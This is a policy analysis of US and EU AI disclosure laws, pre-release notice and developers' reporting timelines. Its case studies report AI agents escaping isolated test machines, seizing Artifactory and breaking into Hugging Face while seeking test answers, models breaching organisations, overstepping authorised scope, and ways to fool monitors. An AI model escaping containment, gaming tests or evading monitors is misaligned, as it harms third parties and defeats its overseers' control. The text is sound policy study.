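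The AI Act also requires developers to give businesses that build their own products on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Signatories to the code promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A company building an email assistant could reasonably ask how often prompt injection succeeds against the model, since it needs to understand that limitation. The developer might reply that the figure is confidential, because the Act also protects trade secrets. A law firm that only subscribes to a finished chatbot can't use this rule, because it isn't building a product on the model.

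The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but fines don't compensate them.

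### Trust but verify

The California report best explains why legislators settled for summaries. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments have too little evidence about AI's dangers to write detailed safety rules, and that companies hold much of the evidence that exists. Waiting for an industry to volunteer its findings is a poor plan, since tobacco companies publicly disputed the harm of smoking while knowing a great deal about it. But rules based on guesses could force companies to run useless tests for years.

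They proposed requiring information first. Developers would publish how they assess risks and what they find, outsiders would check some of it, and incident reports would show what the tests had missed. They wanted incident reporting to be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They doubted that computing power alone could identify the companies that matter. SB 53 combines computing power with revenue.

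This reasoning is persuasive on rules about how to build a model, but less so as a defence of publishing only summaries. A legislature that lacks evidence has even more reason to ask for the number of attempts and the success rate, at least in confidence. Under the European code, developers can give officials these details without revealing them to hackers.

California's approach has since become known as "trust but verify". Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen the system of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research,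 which could make progress too fast for officials to react.

Their concern about evaluators applies to the weakest part of SB 53, which relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The emergency office receives summaries and incident reports, but the act does not expressly empower it to demand the full test results or to test a model itself. It would struggle to notice if a developer's summary made a bad result look better than it was. It might learn of this from a whistleblower or, from 2028, from an Illinois auditor's published report.

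Singer and colleagues also list choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The first choice is becoming urgent because a developer that finds a more efficient method could train a very capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations and not be covered by the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

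Few people outside the companies and the government know enough to do this checking. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the emergency office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would apply the states' approach nationwide. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would also block certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave many other state AI laws in place. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft had drawn harsh criticism from important members of both parties.

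A House bill of 25 June 2026 deals with incident reporting. By mid-October, neither that bill nor a proposal from senators that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce had become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

President Trump tried to discourage states from regulating AI with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from those whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* observes that several states narrowed their plans, but the order didn't stop California, New York or Illinois.

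California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, although developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois's text accepts a federal rule as a substitute only if that rule also requires independent audits. A weak federal reporting law would therefore leave the state duties in place, unless Congress expressly overrode them.

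### One bad result under each law

On 1 March 2027, a large developer finds that its new model, working alone, takes over a simulated hospital network in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer has signed the European code and does business in all three states. It decides that the result crosses its own threshold for catastrophic risk, adds safeguards, and puts the model on sale in America and Europe on 15 March.

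| Law | Who learns about the result | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public | A summary of the assessment and its result, and the extent of outside testing | By 15 March |
| New York RAISE Act | The public | The same | By 15 March |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public | The same, in a machine-readable format under the Senate's text | By 15 March, or not until 2028 on McDermott's reading |
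| EU code | The AI Office | The test results, with sample transcripts | By 15 March, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU AI Act | Businesses building on the model | Documentation of its capabilities and limitations | When they plan to build on the model |
| Federal AI law | Nobody | Nothing | Never |

The public may never see the figure of 30 in 100. The developer could instead write that the model "can carry out some network attacks without human help" and that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That summary is fair if the safeguards work, but it is probably misleading if the developer has only told the model to refuse and testers got past the refusals in an afternoon. In that case, all three attorneys general could sue. None of the states requires an incident report here, because nobody was hurt and the testers were deliberately looking for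 this behaviour.

If the developer runs the test on 1 May instead, almost seven weeks after the release, the three states don't require it to publish anything new about the model. It must follow its own framework, which may call for better safeguards, and it must stop claiming that the model can't attack networks. But it can leave the March report on its website until it substantially modifies the model or releases another one. Under the European code, it must update the Model Report and send the update to the AI Office if the result undermines its case for the model's safety. A customer in either place could sign a year's contract in June without hearing about the test.

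Suppose that in July criminals use the model to shut down a real hospital in Europe, and one patient dies. The European code gives the developer ten days to report the death once it learns that its model was probably involved, or two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible. The three states might receive no report, because the developer can argue that it never lost control of the model, since the model did what the criminals intended, and that one death is far short of a catastrophe. If the attack had killed 60 people, the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and California within 15 days. Those reports would go to officials, who may keep them confidential, and none of the state laws requires the developer to send the hospital a copy.

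## Must governments be told about a model before it is released?

The main reports that state laws require on a frontier model are due when the developer deploys it, so officials in California may learn what it can do on the same day as its first customers. Some duties start earlier. A developer that plans to sell a very large model in Europe must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing how large it will be. California also collects periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and New York will do so from January 2027. No US federal law requires such early notice or risk summaries, but the federal government sees many models early because developers agree to show them.

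### What a model does before its release

Release is a late trigger for notifying governments, because developers can use a model themselves before customers can. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to improve the training of later ones, according to a company statement in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Charnock and colleagues note Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average.

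A model used for AI research can cause harm that no customer would see. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that research agents inside AI companies have an insider's access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

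Models can also affect outside systems while they are being tested. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A report on release day comes too late to warn a government department about testing that has already affected its website.

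It is hard to say which earlier moment the law should use instead. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view. Sarma and colleagues are also cautious about how far this automation has gone. No AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and it is unclear how much AI is speeding up the research, partly because companies don't report on it systematically.

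### Notice to Brussels

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models that reach the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. They must do so without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Developers have to book computing power in advance, so they usually know well before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins.

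A developer that decides on 1 January to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe must notify the Commission by 15 January. If training ends in June and the model goes on sale in September, officials will know about it roughly eight months before customers do.

The government still learns little about the model from the notice. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and can add reasons why this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It doesn't have to forecast the model's abilities or give a release date, and in January it may not know them. Another developer planning a run of the same size would send much the same notice, even if one run produced a slightly better chatbot and the other a model that could break into hospital networks.

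Some important models may not require a notice. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so a company could spend months making a much stronger version of an old model without having to give a new notice. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers and has no plan to sell it can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

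### California's summaries of internal risk

SB 53 covers models the developer never sells. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. Its published framework must also explain how it manages internal risks, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. New York's law requires confidential quarterly summaries of the same kind.

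Charnock and colleagues observe that SB 53 doesn't specify which facts about an internal model the developer should disclose. A developer could conclude in its summary that the risk from all its internal models is acceptable without mentioning that one of them is new, how much more capable it is than the last, or that it will be released in a month. The summary also doesn't have to cover dangers short of a catastrophe.

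Because the summaries are three months apart, a developer could start using a model internally and announce it between two of them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it.

### The federal duty of 2023

For about fifteen months, the United States had a federal reporting duty that applied at an earlier stage than California's or Europe's. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models with serious military or security uses. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, to apply until the department set its own.

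Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The department sent its first demands for information within months.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Each company would have reported whether it had done a training run above the threshold or planned one within the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies.

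A government with that information would have had a rough list of the large models expected over the following year, including some that were only planned. It still might not have known when they would go on sale or how good they would be, since the result of training is hard to predict from a plan. Some critics also doubted that a law about defence production could support permanent reporting on commercial software. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalized the rule.

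### Testing by agreement

American officials now learn about unreleased models mainly through voluntary testing. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, the federal testing centre, now called CAISI, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and later added Google, Microsoft and xAI. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests several of these developers' models. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) describes voluntary testing as part of an effort to prevent strict rules in both countries.

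Testers can discover things that a notice to the EU leaves out, such as whether a model can attack a network without help. But the developer decides which model to share and when, and it can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. A tester who gets a finished model three weeks before its launch has little time to find rare behaviour and even less to warn anyone about it.

The American centre is also badly short of resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's reporting lines. Some critics fear that politics or the industry will influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring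 it more money. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million.

Telling the government about a model before release may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, a developer would be unwise to release a model without telling the government first, even if the law doesn't require it. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An unpublished framework may still give officials early access, but outsiders can't tell which models officials saw or whether they treated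 every company alike.

Testers could see much more if they worked inside the companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded third-party evaluators. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the rest of the industry and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could follow a model from its first snapshots to its release. Whether a government hears about a problem would depend on the evaluator's terms, because a company could admit outsiders without letting them report what they see.

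### The accord and the task force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't give the government advance notice of models either. Its signatories promised strong internal controls on their models' capabilities, teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). When an auditor reports a danger to a board committee, the company can decide whether to tell anyone else.

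On 3 December the administration and the six companies agreed on dates for setting up controls, but none of these dates is a deadline for telling the government about a new model. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is useful well before a release.

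Federal officials may ask for more. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. It has already told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

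According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting and gave the visa applications as an example of why. He also wants the government to be informed at each step of development without holding companies back. Incident reports alone can't do that, because they come after something has gone wrong. If he wants officials to hear about a model before its first incident, he will have to recommend a separate duty.

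### What should developers say about internal models?

Charnock and colleagues describe in the most detail what such a duty might cover. They sort information about a developer's internal models into four categories and consider the risks of disclosing each.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones; share of internal computing they use | Shows sudden jumps and the pace of automation | Reveals a new training run to competitors, who may speed up their own |
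| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Gives away working methods and may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors; scores on tests of misbehaviour | Lets experts find weaknesses | Shows an attacker where the weaknesses are |
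| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows whether anyone can misuse the models unchecked | Embarrasses a developer with weak rules and may discourage it from examining them |

They suggest sharing sensitive details only with regulators and trusted testers, and they also suggest ways to disclose particular facts. A developer could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to and publish this after a short delay. It could report the growth in its internal computing as a normalised figure, which would show acceleration without revealing how many chips it has.

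The case for letting outsiders examine safeguards is strong. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic might have missed them if it had not let an outsider test the systems.

The proposal is less convincing about protecting developers' reputations. Confidentiality protects a developer from bad press, but not from a regulator who dislikes what the report contains. Charnock and colleagues accept this but reply that developers benefit from finding problems early. That is often true, though a company a month from a major launch may prefer to delay finding them.

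The proposal would give priority to four facts: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how far internal models differ from public ones in important abilities, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process a human expert reviews. The comparison with public models would be the most useful for a government preparing for a release. If an internal model can take over a simulated hospital network in 60 of 100 attempts and the best public model can do so in 5, officials know how large the coming jump is, but not its date, which the proposal doesn't cover.

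Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use internal models. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a model introduced between reports can go unreported until the next one is due. Requiring a report after a significant change is more informative, provided the developer notices the change and admits that it is significant. Combining the two seems sensible. The quarterly report could be short when nothing important had happened, and an official would still notice if it didn't arrive.

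### AI that builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has focused on how developers use AI to build their next models. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the group's framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work while Clayton's task force decides how to deal with developers.

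In an August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that each covered developer send the federal government a confidential quarterly report on how far it has automated its research, and report material changes within four business days. Government examiners and accredited private auditors would check the developers, and a court could halt development or internal deployment.

Suppose AI agents make 20 per cent of the changes to a developer's training code without human review in March and 70 per cent in April. No new model exists yet, so there is nothing to test and no release to announce. Under the blueprint, the government would probably hear about the change within days. Under SB 53, it might appear briefly in the next quarterly summary if the developer's risk assessment mentioned it.

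A figure like this can show a change without showing its consequences. Sarma and colleagues note that several developers already say AI writes most of their new code. However, the 70 per cent might be routine maintenance. Officials would need to know what the agents were changing and whether the resulting models were improving faster.

Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers to regulate developers instead of individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that a system's abilities now come from the base model, the software around it and the computing power it uses, so a review of one model can miss a good deal. Regulating developers would cover an old model that becomes much stronger through further training, which Article 52 may miss. In May the group suggested covering companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to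 train frontier models or earn at least $500 million from AI.

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. If the legislature adopted the testing requirement, independent testers could see a model while its developer was still training it.

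In February, Hyperdimensional opposed safety standards for automated research because it doubted that policymakers could design good ones, though it conceded that the public was relying mostly on faith in the companies. That objection is weaker against a duty to report, because officials can ask how much of the training code AI agents write without first deciding how much is safe.

### False alarms, leaks and wrong forecasts

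Governments want early notice because preparation takes time. If officials hear in July that a model due in September is very good at attacking hospital software, they can ask the software's makers to look for flaws and fix them, and ask hospitals to install the updates. If officials hear only on release day, criminals may use the model to exploit those flaws before hospitals have installed the updates.

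Some warnings will be wrong, but acting on them can still save money overall. Suppose officials receive ten warnings a year, and each leads hospitals to spend $20 million on urgent repairs. Three of the ten models turn out to be as dangerous as expected, and for each of those the repairs prevent $200 million of damage. The repairs cost $200 million in total and prevent $600 million of damage. They would break even if only one warning in ten were right. If false alarms led half the hospitals to ignore every warning, the cost and the savings would both halve, and the net gain would drop from $400 million to $200 million.

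Leaks raise the cost of warning the government. If one warning in twenty reaches a competitor and costs the developer $300 million in lost sales, leaks add an average of $15 million to the cost of each warning, or $150 million a year. At least two of the ten warnings would then have to be right to justify the cost. This overstates the harm to society, because much of what the developer loses goes to a competitor. A leak to foreign spies could be worse, since they would learn which company's weights to steal. The government can reduce both risks by keeping the report confidential and asking only for the release date and the model's main abilities, not its design.

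Officials could also use the first notice to book testers, at a cost of perhaps $1 million, and ask hospitals to act only if the tests confirmed the danger. With perfect tests, the ten warnings would cost $70 million instead of $200 million and still prevent $600 million of damage. Real tests make mistakes and use up some of the time for repairs, so this works best when the first notice comes early.

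In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that such measures should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk never appears. This is a good standard, and a short confidential notice probably meets it, because developers already keep test results, training plans and launch calendars for their own use. A requirement to delay every release while officials studied the notice would be much harder to defend by that standard.

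Forecasts are the hardest part of advance notice. A developer that expects to release a model in June may find a flaw in May and cancel the release. It may also underestimate a model, as Anthropic did when it gave its staff access to early versions of Mythos Preview without knowing how badly they could behave. Even an honest notice that day would not have mentioned the danger. Officials would have learned much more if the developer had been required to update the notice after bad tests or incidents.

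If the law punished developers for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, they would write vague ones, such as "A more capable model may become available next year", which would be safe for the developer but useless to the government. A better rule would require a range of dates, the latest test results and the reasons for any change, and would punish developers only for statements they didn't believe. Officials could check this by comparing each forecast with the company's internal documents from the same day. They might find, for example, that a developer told the government "September at the earliest" while its launch team was preparing for July.

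## What have developers disclosed, and how quickly?

Frontier developers publish long safety documents, but readers can't easily tell from them whether a company has kept its promises or how soon it would report bad news. In 2025, two groups of researchers graded what companies promise and what they reveal. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence about the speed of disclosure, because OpenAI later published many of the dates.

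### Grading the promises

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Six others had promised one but didn't publish it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

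A company could score from 0 per cent on each criterion, if it never mentioned the subject, to 100 per cent, if its treatment was exemplary. One researcher gave the first score and two others reviewed it. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". The overall score weights four areas equally.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
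|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These grades are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop it. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting what others already do.

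Companies were weakest at defining how much risk they would accept, which matters most for disclosure. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. A developer that promises to stop at an "unacceptable" risk can publish almost any test result without admitting that it should have stopped. California fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues think it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

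Because the study grades documents rather than conduct, a careless company can outscore a careful one that writes little. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, published in August.

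A company can also earn a good grade for setting a threshold so high that nothing would reach it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, and they publish the reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had graded.

### Grading the disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 facts about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

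According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The fall of 18 points exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised the indicators and assessed a different set of companies. The index is also only loosely about dangerous test results. Many of its points are for facts about training data or environmental impact, so a bank can't use a score of 40 to learn how often an agent exceeds its authority. A company gets the same credit for a fact whether it publishes the fact on launch day or six months later.

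Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives. That was a fair reading in December 2025. California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, so neither set of grades can show the law's effects.

### Three months of warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, on machines that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its technical report on 26 August.

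The first sign came on 8 May, when an agent tried to get online through Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied the test machines with software packages. Other agents succeeded by 26 May, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

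By 4 July the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found the next day that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down that copy, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got online through a different flaw.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that its own agents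 were the attackers.

The table sets this beside the other cases for which some dates are public.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use exposed Hugging Face login tokens | 13 and 26 May | Not established; a team saw related activity around 26 May | Not established | 26 August |
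| OpenAI's agents take over Artifactory | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June; extent found on 5 July | JFrog learned of the flaw on 6 July | In full on 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Suspicion on 19 July; cause found on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents use accounts on four other services | July | By 28 July | OpenAI contacted the services; dates not established | 28 July |
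| Claude models break into three organisations | Tests going back to April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | Not established | Not established | September, from Reuters |

The row on Claude comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the row on the German website comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At least three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's tests and its announcement. Anthropic may not have noticed the break-ins when they happened, so it may have known about them for less time than that.

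### Unknown or withheld?

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that measures the delay from the start of the attack. By OpenAI's dates, the delay was nine days, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious on its own network for the first eight. It told Hugging Face a day after noticing and the public a day after that. If those dates are right, OpenAI was slow to detect the attack but disclosed it quickly once it had.

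The seven weeks before that are harder to classify. Somebody at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet by late May, and somebody else decided on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communications, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. So some employees had the facts, but the people who could have warned anyone did not. When a duty runs from the time the company "discovers" an incident, as California's does, there is plenty of room to argue about which employee's knowledge counts.

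An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. In May the agents used several login tokens that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally left in public view. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the agents started that attack similarly, using 14 exposed credentials from a public dataset. If OpenAI had reported the May tokens to Hugging Face, the company could have cancelled them and searched for more.

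JFrog learned of the flaw in its product the day after OpenAI found the damage. OpenAI followed software companies' established customs for privately reporting flaws to one another. There was no such custom for telling a company that a developer's test model might be trying to get into its systems.

Fast disclosure can also be less accurate. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" for the attack. A customer choosing a contract that week would naturally have concluded that a stronger model would be released soon. A week later OpenAI explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack. The first post had sensibly labelled its findings as preliminary, but many readers will have seen only that post.

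Outside reviewers could not determine what OpenAI had known. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and neither period includes May.

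The table can't give a typical delay, because it contains only the incidents that became public. If half of all incidents came out after ten days and the other half never did, the average delay among the known cases would still be ten days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to models escaping containment, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to admit. By late August Meta had reported a break-in too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

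More cases became known in the autumn. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. The visa applications by Anthropic's agents were public knowledge by mid-October.

### Warnings before a release

OpenAI gave its clearest early warning about a model on 7 August 2026, when it said it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the level on 1 September and began the release on 3 September, 27 days after the public warning and two days after the confirmation.

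A customer could use the August statement without knowing any test scores. A law firm about to commit to GPT-5.6 Sol for a year now knew that OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, so it could ask for the right to switch, or sign for three months instead. It still didn't know the new model's price or release date. A hospital could bring forward its software updates, but it couldn't tell which of its programs were most at risk.

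Governments could do more with the warning. An official who read it on 7 August could request access to the model, or ask OpenAI which systems its testers had broken into and warn the makers of those systems. But the statement did not oblige OpenAI to answer.

The public learned about the next model from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters repeated this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Companies that had put off a purchase until the October release could stop waiting. Those already running agents on GPT-6 Astra had good reason to ask OpenAI how that model had done on the same tests.

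OpenAI seems to have acted responsibly in holding back the model that failed the test. But customers of a related model may need the result even though the failed model isn't for sale, and they learned of it from a newspaper. Officials who rely on leaks are worse off than those who receive reports, since a leak comes whenever a source decides to talk and contains only what that source knows.

### The late model cards of 2025

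Disclosure at launch was less consistent a year earlier. Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Hersey reported that, as late as September, campaigners feared Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models let it avoid keeping its promises on testing and transparency.

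SB 53 now makes both excuses harder to use, because it requires a report at deployment, whatever the developer calls the release. Google could still argue that an experimental version was only released for testing, but that would be hard to defend for a model open to millions of people. OpenAI couldn't exempt a model like GPT-4.1 just by declaring that it isn't at the frontier, because coverage depends on the computing power used in training. Outsiders often can't check whether a model is covered, because few developers publish that figure.

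Developers published the documentation for the main launches of 2026 on time. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day in February, and Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview with the announcement in April.

### The first complaint under SB 53

That February system card led to the first public allegation that a company had broken the California law. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" hacking ability. At that level, its framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

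OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if the model can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex can't. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also admitted that it has no definitive test for such independence and relies on proxies and its staff's judgement.

Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing long tasks alone, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The point about clearing up ambiguity seems stronger, because leading a ranking doesn't prove that a model crosses OpenAI's own threshold.

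The argument is about who gets to interpret a framework. A developer that interprets its own framework can escape almost any promise by explaining on launch day what it meant. If a court reads the words as an ordinary reader would, developers have a reason to write them carefully or to promise less. No court has considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

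### The attack that nobody had to report

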